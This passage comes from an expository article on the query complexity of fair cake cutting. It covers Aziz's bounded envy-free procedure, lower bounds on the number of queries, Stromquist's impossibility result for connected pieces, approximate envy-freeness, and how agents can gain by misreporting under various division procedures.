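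The centre compares these losses with a threshold that is 1/K for the cutter, where K = 4n², and is divided by K at each further link. The chain must contain an agent a whose loss is above her threshold, followed by an agent b whose loss is at or below hers. The centre gives h's piece to b. Another chain leads from h back to b, and each agent on it takes the next agent's new piece. Everyone then has one new piece, and nobody has lost more than b's threshold. Agent a now has a lead over b of at least K−1 times that threshold, measured, like the losses, as a fraction of her own value for the residue.

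The shrinking threshold guarantees a wide difference between the agent just above it and the agent just below it, whereas with the same threshold for everyone they might have differed by almost nothing. However, the quantities involved can become tiny. K is 36 for three agents and 400 for ten, and with ten agents the envy that repair has to remove may be as little as 2 × 10⁻²⁹ of the residue.

### Repairing the envy

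To begin the repair, the centre cuts nearly all of the residue into n large shares and n(n−1) small buffers, parts that every agent values almost alike. Each buffer is worth about twice the greatest envy that reassignment may have caused. For each agent's bundle, the centre makes a pile with n−1 buffers in front, then the bundle, then a large share. It makes one certified trim of the n piles and gives each agent a pile. Trimming removes cake from the front of a pile, so it uses up the buffers before it can reach the bundle.

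Aziz illustrates this with three agents, here called Ann, Fay and Gus, whose valuations differ from those used earlier. Each values the residue at 72. Ann holds the first bundle, Fay the second and Gus the third. Ann values the bundles at 8, 5 and 4, Fay at 4, 7 and 4, and Gus at 4, 5 and 4, so Gus envies Fay by 1. Everyone values each buffer at 2 and each large share at 20, so every pile contains an extra 24.

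| Agent | Ann's pile | Fay's pile | Gus's pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 32 | 29 | 28 |
| Fay | 28 | 31 | 28 |
| Gus | 28 | 29 | 28 |

The centre trims half a buffer, worth 1, from Fay's pile. Gus now values her pile at 28, as much as his own, so the envy is gone. Only the half-buffer is left over, so the residue has fallen from 72 to 1. Without buffers, the trim would have taken a fifth of Fay's bundle, which could reduce her lead over agents she already dominates.

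By the counting test, a trim never reaches a bundle. Let the level of a pile be the number of whole buffers it still has, or −1 if the trim has cut into the bundle or the share behind it. At least one pile stays whole, at level n−1. If some pile were at level −1, there would be an empty level in between, because n piles cannot fill all n+1 possible levels. Every pile above the empty level would have at least one more whole buffer than any pile below it. That buffer outweighs the small envy, so the original owners of the upper piles would strictly prefer their own piles to every lower one. Only the original owners of the lower piles could then have a favourite among the lower piles, so there would be at most as many such agents as lower piles. But the lower piles are all trimmed, so by the counting test there must be more such agents than lower piles, which is a contradiction.

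After repair, the agent with the useful lead dominates whoever holds the other bundle. Let α be the envy that repair allows for, measured as a fraction of her value for the residue. With three agents, her lead is at least 35α. Unequal additions to the bundles can reduce this lead by up to 6α, which leaves at least 29α. The new residue is worth at most 18α to her, so her lead exceeds its whole value.

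In the first example, Fay values her own piece at 1 more than Ann's, and Gus values his at 3/2 more than Ann's. Repair reduces the residue to at most 1/72 of its earlier value to each agent, so Fay and Gus both now dominate Ann. They leave after one more equal cutting, and Ann gets the rest.

To make the nearly equal shares, Aziz adapts a method by Noga Alon and Andrei Graur for splitting a necklace fairly among thieves. The centre repeatedly cuts only the pieces of the residue it has not yet assigned to a single share. It makes each cut at a weighted median of the agents' halfway marks, so their total value for either side is at most three quarters of their total value for the piece. The number of queries therefore grows with the logarithm of the precision. In Psomas's procedure it grows with the precision itself, so for tolerances like 10⁻²⁹ his procedure needs exponentially many queries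 and Aziz's only polynomially many.

### Finding the trim with medians

Earlier procedures found certified trims by searching through orders of agents and pieces, which took exponentially many queries in the worst case. Aziz's procedure needs on the order of n⁵ log n queries for each trim.

If the centre knew which agent would end up with which piece, trimming would be easy. It would keep an upper limit on what each agent's share is worth to her, starting with no limit. In each round, it would cut every piece to the longest suffix that no agent values above her limit, then lower each holder's limit to her value for the suffix she holds. After at most n rounds, the limits would equal the true values of the agents' shares in the certified division.

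Suppose Fay and Gus, with their valuations from the first example, share only the left and right thirds. Fay values these at 1 and 4, and Gus values them at 1 and 5. In the certified division, Fay gets the left third and Gus gets the last quarter of the right third, which is worth 1 to Fay and 5/4 to Gus. The next table shows the limits under both possible assignments.

| Round | Correct assignment: Fay's limit | Correct assignment: Gus's limit | Wrong assignment: Fay's limit | Wrong assignment: Gus's limit |
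|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5/4 | 16/25 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 1 | 5/4 | 256/625 | 64/125 |

Limits from a correct assignment never fall below the true values, but limits from a wrong one can keep falling. Within n rounds, every assignment's limits are at or below the true values. The centre could therefore find the true values by trying all n! assignments and taking the highest limit for each agent. But different assignments lead to questions about different points of the cake, and with ten agents there are 3,628,800 assignments.

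Aziz's solution lets all the assignments share one set of questions. In each round, the centre sorts the limits it would have to ask about and selects a small number at regular intervals in the list. It asks only about these and rounds every other limit up to the next selected one. Each round then takes on the order of n³ queries, however many assignments there are.

Rounding up can only loosen a limit, so the limits for correct assignments still never fall below the true values. The limits for some wrong assignments may now stay above those values, so the highest limit is no longer reliable. But after 4n rounds, at least five eighths of the assignments have limits at or below the true value for every agent, so each agent's median limit is at most the true value.

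The centre then tests whether the medians are the true values by checking whether the ties they imply can form a certified division. If so, it has found the trim. If not, it learns of an agent whose median is too low. Her limit is above that median in every correct assignment, so the centre can discard every assignment that puts her limit at or below it. This removes at least half of the assignments.

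With Fay and Gus there are only two assignments, and Aziz takes the lower of the two limits as the median. After eight rounds the medians are 256/625 and 64/125, which are both too low. The test identifies Fay, so the centre discards the wrong assignment, and the next attempt succeeds.

Each failed test halves the number of remaining assignments, so ten agents need at most 22 attempts and a hundred agents at most 525. Each attempt takes on the order of n⁴ queries. However, the centre has to keep track of every remaining assignment between queries, and 20 agents start with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The Robertson–Webb model does not count this work. In the form Aziz describes, the procedure is therefore efficient in queries but not in computation. Mackenzie and Suzuki's randomised procedure is polynomial in both, on average.

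### The total

At most n² rounds include a repair, and each of these takes on the order of n⁵ log n queries, for a total of order n⁷ log n. This bound is Aziz's main theorem, which also has a formal proof in the proof checker Lean. It holds for every valid way of answering cut queries, and the procedure can follow the strict version of the Robertson–Webb rules within the same bound.

A variant that uses an argument from a note by Ariel Procaccia saves a factor of n. The same cutter divides n−1 successive residues before any repair, which gives the centre enough new pieces to create a dominated group at once. If that group contains more than half of the agents, a second repair makes its members dominate the outsiders, so the outsiders can divide the residue instead. Either way, at most half of the agents remain. The numbers of trims in successive stages then add up to order n, and the total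 is order n⁶ log n.

Aziz worked extensively with the language models ChatGPT and Claude on the mathematics and the exposition.

### Why n² questions are necessary

Procaccia proved in 2009 that envy-free division takes at least on the order of n² queries, because the centre has to learn enough from each agent to compare her share with all the others. A proportional division needs only on the order of n log n queries, because each agent has to judge only her own share.

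Suppose every agent answers as if she had Ann's valuation, with density 1 everywhere. The division must be envy-free if every agent really has this valuation, so every share must have total length 1/n.

The points that came up in questions to one agent split the cake into intervals. The centre knows how much each interval is worth to her, but not how that value is spread within it. If another agent's share contains part of one of these intervals but not all of it, all of the interval's value to her might lie in that part. The other agent's share would then be worth more than 1/n to her, and her own would be worth at most 1/n, so she would envy him.

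Every share must therefore consist of whole intervals, so there are at least n intervals and at least n−1 points between them. A query involves at most two points, so the centre must ask each agent at least (n−1)/2 questions, or at least n(n−1)/2 in total. For 100 agents this is 4,950 questions, while Even and Paz's procedure finds a proportional division with 672.

### The order n³ result

For 17 years, nobody improved the order of Procaccia's lower bound for deterministic procedures. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026), posted in December on the repository Hexagon, raised it to n³ and gave a procedure that achieves it. The procedure works for all valuations and every valid reply to a cut query.

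*Tight Deterministic Bounds* gets its upper bound by counting the n² comparisons between n agents and n bundles. The procedure settles each comparison permanently, using on the order of n queries on average, for a total of order n³. Like Mackenzie and Suzuki's procedure, it makes payments in cake. It calculates a price for each bundle so that, at these prices, each agent likes the bundle assigned to her best. Where these comparisons leave some slack, the procedure uses the payments to turn it into lasting domination.

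The proof uses the sum of the cubes of the group sizes to measure progress. If a group of ten splits into groups of four and six, the sum falls from 1,000 to 64 + 216 = 280. In general, a split into groups of a and b lowers the sum by 3ab(a+b). Since the sum starts at n³ and falls with each split, it can be used to bound the work. The count also involves graphs that link agents to bundles, in which every link belongs to some complete assignment of bundles to agents. Relatively few links are enough to certify that a graph has this property.

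The proof of the lower bound divides the agents into groups and assigns each group a secret digit, which it encodes by moving tiny amounts of value within the agents' valuations. A correct procedure must make on the order of n² queries to each group to learn its digit, which adds up to order n³ across the groups.

The bound holds even if all the densities are smooth and arbitrarily close to uniform, and even if shares may consist of any number of intervals. Agents with exactly uniform densities could divide the cake into equal lengths. But envy-freeness is an exact requirement, so the centre can't ignore small differences.

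An AI model wrote most of the text of *Tight Deterministic Bounds*. Hexagon labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". According to Gasarch, the paper's provenance statement names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and deliberately lists no human authors. Eleven researchers are listed as contributors, among them Aziz, Mackenzie, Suzuki, Procaccia, Psomas, Brânzei, Shah and Ye. They plan to publish an extended version written by people within a few months.

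### Randomised procedures

The n³ lower bound applies only to deterministic procedures, although Gasarch's summary extends it to all procedures. For randomised ones, Alireza Farhadi and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi proved in November 2026 that order n² queries are necessary on average, even if the procedure only has to succeed with some fixed probability. In the same month, Mackenzie and Suzuki reduced the average number of queries in their randomised procedure from order n³⁰ to order n⁵, up to logarithmic factors. The deterministic procedure now uses fewer queries than that, so the best possible average is between order n² and order n³.

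Mackenzie and Suzuki's procedure is randomized, but any division it returns is exactly envy-free. It makes tentative choices, checks from the recorded values that they meet every condition exactly, and tries again if they don't. A single attempt at its repair step succeeds more than 98% of the time, and the procedure stops with probability 1. A version with a fixed limit on queries sometimes reports failure but never returns a division that leaves someone envious.

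The average is taken over the procedure's random choices, with the agents' valuations fixed beforehand, so it does not cover a liar who sees each random point before replying. Such a liar might be able to make the attempts fail more often. An honest agent would still envy nobody in any division the procedure returned. Lies cannot push Aziz's procedure, or any other bounded procedure, past its limit.

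## What no finite number of questions can secure

The bounded envy-free procedures may give an agent many separate intervals. Stromquist proved in 1980 that envy-free divisions into connected pieces exist for any number of agents, and his moving-knife procedure finds one for three. But Stromquist (2008) proved in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* that, for three or more agents, no finite procedure always finds such a division, even if the number of questions has no fixed limit.

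### Valuations with only one pair of fair cuts

If Bob gets the left piece, Ann the middle and Carol the right, nobody envies anybody as long as the left cut falls between 0.3 and 1/3 and the right cut between 2/3 and 0.7. Stromquist's proof uses valuations that leave no such room to move the cuts, which he calls rigid measure systems. Three new agents, Hal, Ida and Joy, form such a system. Each has density 9/8 on two thirds of the cake and 3/4 on the other third. The table gives their values in eighths of the cake's value.

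| Agent | [0,1/3] | [1/3,2/3] | [2/3,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ida | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Joy | 3 | 2 | 3 |

With cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, Hal can have the left piece, Ida the middle and Joy the right. Alternatively, Joy can have the left, Hal the middle and Ida the right. Either way, each gets 3/8 and values no other piece more. No other pair of cuts works:

- If the middle piece grows at one end or both and shrinks at neither, Hal and Ida both insist on it.
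- If it shrinks at one end or both and grows at neither, nobody will take it.
- If both cuts move right, the left piece gains a sliver p from the middle piece, which gains a sliver q from the right piece. Hal and Joy now prefer the left piece to the right one, so Ida must take the right. She accepts it only if p is worth at least twice as much to her as q. Every density lies between √2/2 and √2, so p must then be longer than q. Hal would accept the middle piece only if q were worth at least twice as much to him as p, which would make q the longer one. He therefore insists on the left piece, and so does Joy, who values the middle even less.
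- If both cuts move left, the same argument shows that Ida and Joy both insist on the right piece.

### An adversary who moves the cuts

Hal could mark 1/3 if the centre asked him for a slice worth 3/8, but the number 3/8 depends on all three valuations. Other rigid systems include an agent with the same valuation as Hal but need different cuts.

Stromquist imagines an adversary who answers for all three agents. If the centre first asks Hal for his 3/8 mark, the adversary leaves Hal's valuation alone and alters Ida's and Joy's slightly, within 0.1 of the points 1/3 and 2/3, so that the table holds with 0.376 in place of 3/8 and 0.248 in place of 1/4. Hal still truthfully marks 1/3, but the cuts must now lie where his value from the left end reaches 0.376 and 0.752, at about 0.3342 and 0.6693.

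Whenever a mark would land on a required cut, the adversary makes another change of this kind, small enough to leave every earlier reply true. He makes the changes smaller and smaller, so the valuations converge to a rigid system. If the agents have these limiting valuations, the procedure never marks either of the cuts it needs. It either runs forever or stops with a division that leaves someone envious.

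Stromquist compares this to guessing an arbitrary real number when the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". A centre could work through all the fractions, asking every agent for the mark at each one, and stop as soon as the marks allow an envy-free division. This works for Hal, Ida and Joy, because the list eventually reaches 3/8 and 3/4. If 3/8 is replaced by an irrational number, however, all the agents' values at the required cuts are irrational too, and the procedure never stops.

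The theorem holds even if the centre knows that the agents form a rigid system, can place marks itself and gets all evaluations without asking for them. Randomising doesn't help either, since a procedure that guarantees success must succeed however the coins land. The proof is the same for more than three agents, with each agent valuing two pieces highly and the rest less. Brânzei and Nisan mention, however, that a procedure can find the exact division if every density is a polynomial.

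### Equal satisfaction

A division is equitable if all agents value their own shares equally. For Ann and Bob, the cut at 2/5 is equitable because each values their own share at 3/5. In general, two agents need a cut where their values for the part on the left add up to 1. Ann can mark a point that gives the part on the left any value the centre asks for, but Bob's value for that part is not yet fixed. An adversary can always choose it so that the two values don't add up to 1.

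Procaccia and Wang (2017) proved in *A Lower Bound for Equitable Cake Cutting* that no finite number of queries can guarantee an exactly equitable division, even if shares may consist of many intervals. Cechlárová and Pillárová had already adapted Stromquist's proof to three agents with connected pieces. In their version, each agent values a different piece at more than 2/3, and only one division is both proportional and equitable.

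Cechlárová and Pillárová also give a procedure that makes the agents' values equal to within any chosen ε. It fixes the order of the agents by finding a proportional division, then works out their common value one binary digit at a time. With Bob on the left and Ann on the right, the centre first tries 1/2. Bob marks 1/3, and the rest is worth 2/3 to Ann, so the common value is at least 1/2. The centre then tries 3/4 and 5/8, which are too high because they would leave Ann with only 1/2 and 7/12. The next try, 9/16, is low enough, and the search continues towards 3/5. For n agents, the procedure takes on the order of n(log n + log(1/ε)) queries.

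### Exact division

A division is exact if every agent values every share at 1/n. Such divisions always exist, although they may need n(n−1) cuts. Austin's procedure with two moving knives produces one for two agents, but Robertson and Webb proved that no finite procedure can, as Cechlárová and Pillárová report.

At any stage, the marks made so far split the cake into finitely many intervals, and each possible share is a collection of these. Suppose no collection is worth exactly half to both Ann and Bob. The next mark splits one interval in two. If Ann makes the mark, the question determines how much each part is worth to her, but the adversary can still choose how Bob's value is divided between them. For each new collection, at most one choice makes it worth exactly half to Bob. The adversary therefore has to avoid only finitely many of infinitely many choices, so he can always prevent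 an exact division.

This argument works with a single unknown valuation if the other measure is length. *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2026) studies divisions in which each agent's share must have total length exactly 1/n and be worth at least 1/n to her. This rule suits goods that come in standard sizes, such as appointment slots or plots of land. For such a division, 2n−2 cuts always suffice, and some valuations require that many.

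Yet no finite procedure can always find such a division, even for two agents with the same valuation. Both shares must then have length 1/2 and value 1/2, and an adversary can choose replies that prevent this. If the centre asks for the point that halves the cake's value, he cannot answer 1/2, so he might answer 0.51. Each later question splits an interval in two. If the centre picks the point, he chooses the values of the two parts, and if it asks for a mark at a given value, he chooses the point. Either way, only finitely many replies would give some collection of pieces both length 1/2 and value 1/2, and he avoids them. He also keeps the densities of the two new parts closer and closer to that of the interval they came from, so his replies fit a valuation with density between 1/2 and 2 even if the questions never end.

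Moving knives solve this problem too. Two knives that stay half the cake's length apart can slide from [0,1/2] to [1/2,1]. If the first of these pieces is worth 0.6, the last is worth 0.4, so at some moment the piece between the knives is worth exactly half. Kawase and colleagues use on the order of n²/ε ordinary queries to keep the lengths exact and give each agent at least 1/n − ε.

### Why proportional division is possible

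All these tasks can require the centre to meet several exact conditions at once, even though no agent can check more than one of them. For example, Hal must be indifferent between the left and middle pieces, Ida between the middle and right, and Joy between the left and right. A cut query can meet one agent's condition exactly, but the centre cannot control how the others value the result.

Proportional division requires less. In the last-diminisher procedure, each slice must be worth exactly 1/n to the agent who marked it, but the others need only value it at 1/n or less.

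Proportional division can also require cuts at exact points. If three agents all have Ann's tastes and want connected pieces, the cuts must lie at exactly 1/3 and 2/3. But the centre knows in advance which values to ask for, and any of the three agents can mark the points. For Hal, Ida and Joy, the centre would need to know the number 3/8 before asking.

Envy-free division also requires comparing shares when the pieces may be disconnected, but the centre can then correct a small imbalance with slivers from elsewhere in the cake.

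### Allowing a little envy

In an ε-envy-free division, nobody's envy exceeds ε. If agent i holds the share Xᵢ, the condition is

Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xⱼ) − ε for all agents i and j.

A finite procedure can find a connected division that is envy-free to within ε. Each agent marks the cake into intervals worth a small fraction of ε to her. The centre can then estimate everyone's value for any connected piece closely enough to find such a division without further questions. One must exist, because an exactly envy-free connected division does. Brânzei and Nisan show that this takes on the order of n/ε queries for n agents, so each extra decimal place of accuracy requires ten times as many queries.

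Repeated halving takes far fewer queries when it works, because the number of queries grows with log(1/ε). Making ε a thousand times smaller adds only about ten halvings. The table, based on results that Mackenzie and Suzuki brought together in November 2026, gives the number of cut and evaluation queries for a fixed number of agents.

| Agents | Enough for every valuation | Needed for some valuations |
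|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 queries, with no envy at all | 1 query |
| 3 | Order log(1/ε) | Order log(1/ε) |
| 4 | Order log(1/ε) | Order log(1/ε) |
| 5 | Order log²(1/ε) | Order log(1/ε) |
| 6 | Order 1/ε | Order log(1/ε) |
| 7 or more | Order 1/ε | Order 1/ε^(1/3) |

Brânzei and Nisan proved both bounds for three agents. Their procedure simulates a moving-knife procedure by Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams. Their lower bound uses a more general form of rigid measure system. Stromquist's adversary only has to keep the marks off certain points, but theirs has to keep them out of whole intervals, because a cut close to the right place is now good enough. After each reply, their adversary makes sure a smaller problem of the same kind remains in a gap between the marks.

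### Four and five agents

Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that four agents would need on the order of 1/ε queries. Hollender and Rubinstein (2023), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*, refuted this with a procedure that takes on the order of log²(1/ε) cut and evaluation queries. One agent, say Ann, first cuts the cake into four pieces that she values equally. If that doesn't give an envy-free division, the cuts can move along a path on which the value of her favourite pieces rises steadily and one of two patterns always holds:

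- Ann has three favourite pieces, and at least two of the other agents count the fourth among their favourites.
- Ann has two favourite pieces, and each of the remaining two is a favourite of at least two other agents.

The path ends at an envy-free division. The centre can find this end by repeated halving instead of following the path, because for any given value of Ann's favourite pieces it can efficiently test whether a division with one of the patterns exists. Mackenzie and Suzuki have since reduced the number of queries to order log(1/ε), the lowest possible order.

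Two groups independently published procedures for five agents in November 2026. In *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents*, Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues (2026) abandoned the equal first cut, which had not worked for five. Instead, they prepare one piece fewer than there are agents, so that whichever agent leaves, the others can share those pieces without envying each other.

With three agents, the centre fixes a cut m, called the anchor, and asks each agent for the point that halves the value of [0,m] for her. It cuts at the middle point. At least two agents then find the left part at least as good as the right, and at least two find the right part at least as good as the left, so any two agents can share these parts without envy. When m is 0, everyone prefers [m,1], and when m is 1, nobody does. At some m in between, one agent is indifferent between [m,1] and her favourite of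 the other two pieces, while nobody strictly prefers [m,1]. She takes [m,1], and the other two agents share the two parts of [0,m].

For Ann, Bob and Carol, the right anchor is 8/11 and the other cut is at 4/11, Ann's halfway point. Carol values [4/11,8/11] and [8/11,1] at 9/22 each and takes [8/11,1]. Bob gets [0,4/11], worth 6/11 to him, and Ann gets the middle piece. This division is the mirror image of the one that Stromquist's moving knives produced.

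With five agents, the centre prepares four pieces around the anchor m. One starts at the left end of the cake, one ends at m, one starts at m and one ends at the right end. Gaps may remain on each side of m, but the centre makes the pieces large enough to close at least one. As m moves from 0 to 1, the right-hand gap shrinks from the whole cake to nothing. At some point, an agent is indifferent between this gap and her favourite among the other pieces, and nobody strictly prefers the gap. The right-hand gap therefore can't be empty, so the left-hand gap must be closed. The indifferent agent takes the right-hand gap, and the other four share the four prepared pieces.

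This also proves that envy-free divisions exist for five agents, using only the fact that a quantity changing continuously from negative to positive must be zero at some point. Earlier proofs needed more advanced topology. To turn the proof into a procedure, the centre searches for m and the other cuts by repeated halving, using on the order of log³(1/ε) evaluation queries and no cut queries. The centre needs to know an upper limit on the agents' densities. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues obtained the procedure from ChatGPT 6 Astra in two days, then spent several weeks simplifying it.

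Mackenzie and Suzuki's procedure for five agents needs no limit on densities and takes on the order of log²(1/ε) cut and evaluation queries. It searches only among divisions in which two agents can each take a favourite piece, looking for one in which the other three can do the same. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude developed the proofs in Mackenzie and Suzuki's paper, and the proof checker Lean verified the main query bounds.

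### Seven agents or more

Mackenzie and Suzuki also proved that no such shortcut exists for seven or more agents. They take a long path whose last point is hard to find because each look reveals only a small stretch. They encode this path in the valuations of seven agents so that any division with little enough envy reveals the last point. Each cut or evaluation query reveals no more than a fixed number of looks at the path would, so the centre must ask many questions to find that point.

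A procedure needs at least on the order of 1/ε^(1/3) queries, so making ε a thousand times smaller multiplies this lower bound by ten. The bound holds even when all densities are step functions with values between two positive constants, so the difficulty doesn't depend on extreme preferences. It also applies to the average number of queries made by randomised procedures that succeed at least two thirds of the time. It is not known whether the case of six agents resembles that of five or that of seven.

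For seven agents, exact envy-freeness with disconnected pieces takes a fixed number of questions, while approximate envy-freeness with connected pieces takes more questions as the allowed envy ε shrinks.

### What an honest agent is still promised

Bounded procedures for approximate envy-freeness also protect honest agents. If the number of questions is bounded for every ε, an agent who answers truthfully envies nobody by more than ε, whatever the others reply. If a procedure relies on a bound on densities, her own density must satisfy it, and the centre must correct any reply from the others that would violate it.

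Her share is also close to proportional. She values each of the other n−1 shares at most ε more than her own, and her values for all n shares add up to 1, so her own is worth at least 1/n − (n−1)ε/n. With three agents and ε = 0.001, that is at least 0.3326, compared with 1/3.

An honest agent has the same protection in an approximately exact division, and values every share at 1/n to within ε. Neither exact nor approximate equitability guarantees her such protection.

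## What an agent can gain by lying

An agent who answers honestly is sure of 1/n, but an agent who knows what the others want can often get more by lying to move a cut in her favour. If she is wrong about the others, the same lie can leave her with less than 1/n.

### Moving the cut

Suppose Ann cuts, Bob chooses, and Ann knows that Bob's halfway point is 1/3. If she cuts at 0.34, Bob values [0,0.34] at 0.51 and takes it. Ann keeps [0.34,1], worth 0.66 to her instead of 0.5, and a cut even closer to 1/3 would bring her almost 2/3. But if Bob's halfway point is really 0.4, he takes the right-hand piece and leaves her with 0.34.

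She could gain or lose the same amount, 0.16. The gain and loss are equal for any cut, because the two pieces are worth 1 to her in total. Lying therefore raises her average only if she is more likely than not to guess correctly which piece Bob will take. If they divide only one cake, Bob has no reason to lie, because his reply only decides which piece he gets.

Lying can also go wrong when both agents do it. Suppose each reports a halfway point, the centre cuts midway between the two, and the agent whose mark is further left gets the left piece.

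| Who lies | Bob's mark | Ann's mark | Cut | Bob's value | Ann's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| Ann | 0.333 | 0.34 | 0.337 | 0.505 | 0.663 |
| Bob | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.743 | 0.505 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.415 | 0.378 | 0.415 |

In the last row the order of the marks is reversed, so each agent gets the end of the cake that the other should have had. Both get less than half and envy each other.

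The gains can be much larger. If the cutter wants only the first tenth of the cake and the chooser is Ann, a cut at 1/10 gives the cutter everything she wants. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, prove that six classical procedures, including the last-diminisher procedure, Even and Paz's and Selfridge and Conway's, all allow gains of this size. Honesty guarantees 1/n, and a lie can add as much as 1 − 1/n. Menon and Larson modify Even and Paz's procedure to lower this maximum gain to 1 − 3/(2n) when n is even. For four agents, the maximum falls from 3/4 to 5/8.

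### Waiting for a bigger slice

Ann can gain by lying in the second round of the last-diminisher procedure, after Bob has left with [0,2/9]. Her honest mark is 5/9, and Carol's is 17/27, or about 0.630. If Ann marks 0.629 instead, she still wins the slice, and it is worth 0.41 to her rather than 1/3.

Suppose instead that Ann expects Carol to mark beyond 0.85, so she marks 0.85 herself. If Carol's mark is 0.8, Carol takes [2/9,0.8] and Ann is left with 0.2. But if Carol wins the slice at 17/27, Ann gets the remaining 10/27, which is more than a third. Marking too far to the right hurts Ann only if Carol's mark is beyond 2/3.

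In Selfridge and Conway's procedure, Bob can gain by lying if he knows that Carol wants the right piece. When Ann cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, an honest Bob trims the left piece and gets a share worth 7/18 to him. If he instead claims that the left and middle pieces are already tied, he gets the whole left piece, worth 1/2. But if Carol wanted the left piece too, she would take it, and he would get the middle one, worth 1/3.

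No agent envies another after that lie, but Kyropoulou and colleagues prove that a single liar can gain under this procedure and end up envious. For example, suppose Ann cuts, Bob trims and a new agent, Kim, chooses first. Kim values the trimmed piece at 0.28, the two untrimmed pieces at 0.31 and 0.11, and the trimmings at 0.30. If she is honest, she takes the piece worth 0.31, cuts the trimmings into three parts worth 0.10 each to her and gets one of them, for a total of 0.41.

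If Kim takes the trimmed piece instead, Bob takes the one she values at 0.31 and has to cut the trimmings. Suppose his three parts are worth 0.15, 0.14 and 0.01 to Kim. She takes the first, Ann takes the third, which she likes best, and Bob gets the second. Kim now has 0.43, more than she would have got by being honest, but she values Bob's share at 0.45.

### Truthful procedures

A procedure that always gives Ann the whole cake is truthful but unfair. In *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (2015), Brânzei and Miltersen proved that, for two agents, every truthful deterministic procedure that uses only cut and evaluation queries is a dictatorship, meaning that the same agent gets the whole cake whatever the replies are. With more than two agents, such a procedure always leaves at least one agent with nothing.

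The theorem assumes hungry agents, who give every part of the cake a positive value. Without this condition, the centre could ask Ann for the leftmost point where the cake to its left is worth 1 to her, give her everything up to that point and give Bob the rest. Ann always gets everything she values, so she has no reason to lie, and Bob has no chance to lie because he answers no questions. But if Ann is hungry, her mark is at the right end of the cake and Bob gets nothing.

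The result for three or more agents is weaker because an agent who gets no cake can answer questions without gaining anything by lying. For example, Carol could cut the cake into two pieces she values equally, Bob could choose one and Ann could take the other. Carol gets no cake wherever she cuts, Bob does best by choosing the piece he prefers, and nobody asks Ann anything. The procedure is truthful and two agents get cake, but Ann has no guarantee of a fair share.

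Under the strict version of the Robertson–Webb rules, every boundary between two shares is a point that some agent has marked. If that agent also owns one of the two shares, she would prefer to have marked a point slightly further into her neighbour's share. The centre could discourage this by giving her a worse share when she moves her mark, but the new mark would be the honest one for an agent with a slightly different valuation, who must also have no reason to lie. The theorem shows that for two hungry agents, a procedure can meet both requirements only by giving the whole cake to one of them.

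Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia (2013), in *How to Cut a Cake Before the Party Ends*, had already proved that no truthful envy-free procedure can use a bounded number of queries. This holds even if every density is a step function and the bound may grow with k, the number of points where the densities change. Their own envy-free procedure, which is not truthful, needs at most on the order of n⁶k log k queries for such densities. Their model lets the centre ask about any point and cut anywhere, so the impossibility also holds under the permissive rules.

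### Reporting simple valuations in full

Truthfulness and fairness are compatible if agents report their whole valuations and those valuations are simple enough. Suppose each agent wants certain parts of the cake, values them equally per unit of length and doesn't care about the rest. Kurokawa and colleagues use the example of time on a shared backup server, which is useful to an agent only while her computer is idle. Yiling Chen, John Lai, David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia found a deterministic rule for such agents that is both truthful and envy-free.

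With two agents, the rule discards the parts that neither claims and gives each agent the parts that only she claims. It divides the parts that both claim so that the agents' total lengths are as nearly equal as possible. Suppose Leo wants [0,0.8] and Mia wants [0.4,1], so both want [0.4,0.8]. Leo gets [0,0.4] and a quarter of the shared stretch, and Mia gets the rest of that stretch and [0.8,1], which gives each a total length of 0.5.

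If Leo hides his interest in [0,0.2] to look worse off, the centre discards that part and has a length of 0.8 left to hand out. Leo then gets 0.4, all of it useful to him, instead of 0.5. If he claims more than he wants, he still gets a total length of 0.5, but some of it may be useless to him.

The rule's protection against lying depends on discarding unclaimed cake. If the centre gave that cake to Leo, he would end up with 0.6 after hiding [0,0.2]. For two agents, another rule prevents such gains without discarding anything. It finds the point x where the length Leo claims to the left of x equals the length Mia claims to the right of x. Leo gets what he claims on the left and what Mia doesn't claim on the right, and Mia gets everything else. If Leo hides [0,0.2], that part goes to Mia.

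Such rules don't extend to richer valuations. Bu and colleagues prove that when densities are step functions with several levels, no deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional. This holds even with two hungry agents who report their full valuations, and even if the rule can discard cake.

### Drawing lots

If the centre gives the whole cake to an agent chosen by lot, no agent can gain by lying, because the centre asks no questions. Each agent gets 1/n of the cake on average, but all except one get nothing.

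An exact division, in which every agent values every piece at 1/n, avoids giving the whole cake to one agent by lottery. The centre collects valuations, computes such a division and assigns the pieces at random. A liar can change where the cuts fall, but the n pieces are still worth 1 to her in total, so a random one is worth 1/n to her on average. An honest agent always gets a piece worth exactly 1/n to her.

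No finite number of queries can produce an exact division, so Brânzei and Miltersen use an approximate one, which takes on the order of n²/ε queries. An honest agent is certain to get within ε of 1/n. The procedure is truthful in expectation, so no lie can raise the average value an agent receives, though an agent who likes risk might still prefer to lie.

The drawback is that all surplus disappears. Ann and Bob would each get a half, although a cut at 2/5 would give them 3/5 each. Elchanan Mossel and Omer Tamuz found a way to keep some of the surplus. The centre first draws a division at random and asks each agent to value the piece she would get. If every reply is above 1/n, the division stands. Otherwise the centre uses the exact division and the draw. An agent who understates her value may lose a piece worth more than 1/n to her, and if she overstates it she may get a piece worth less.

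### Obvious lies

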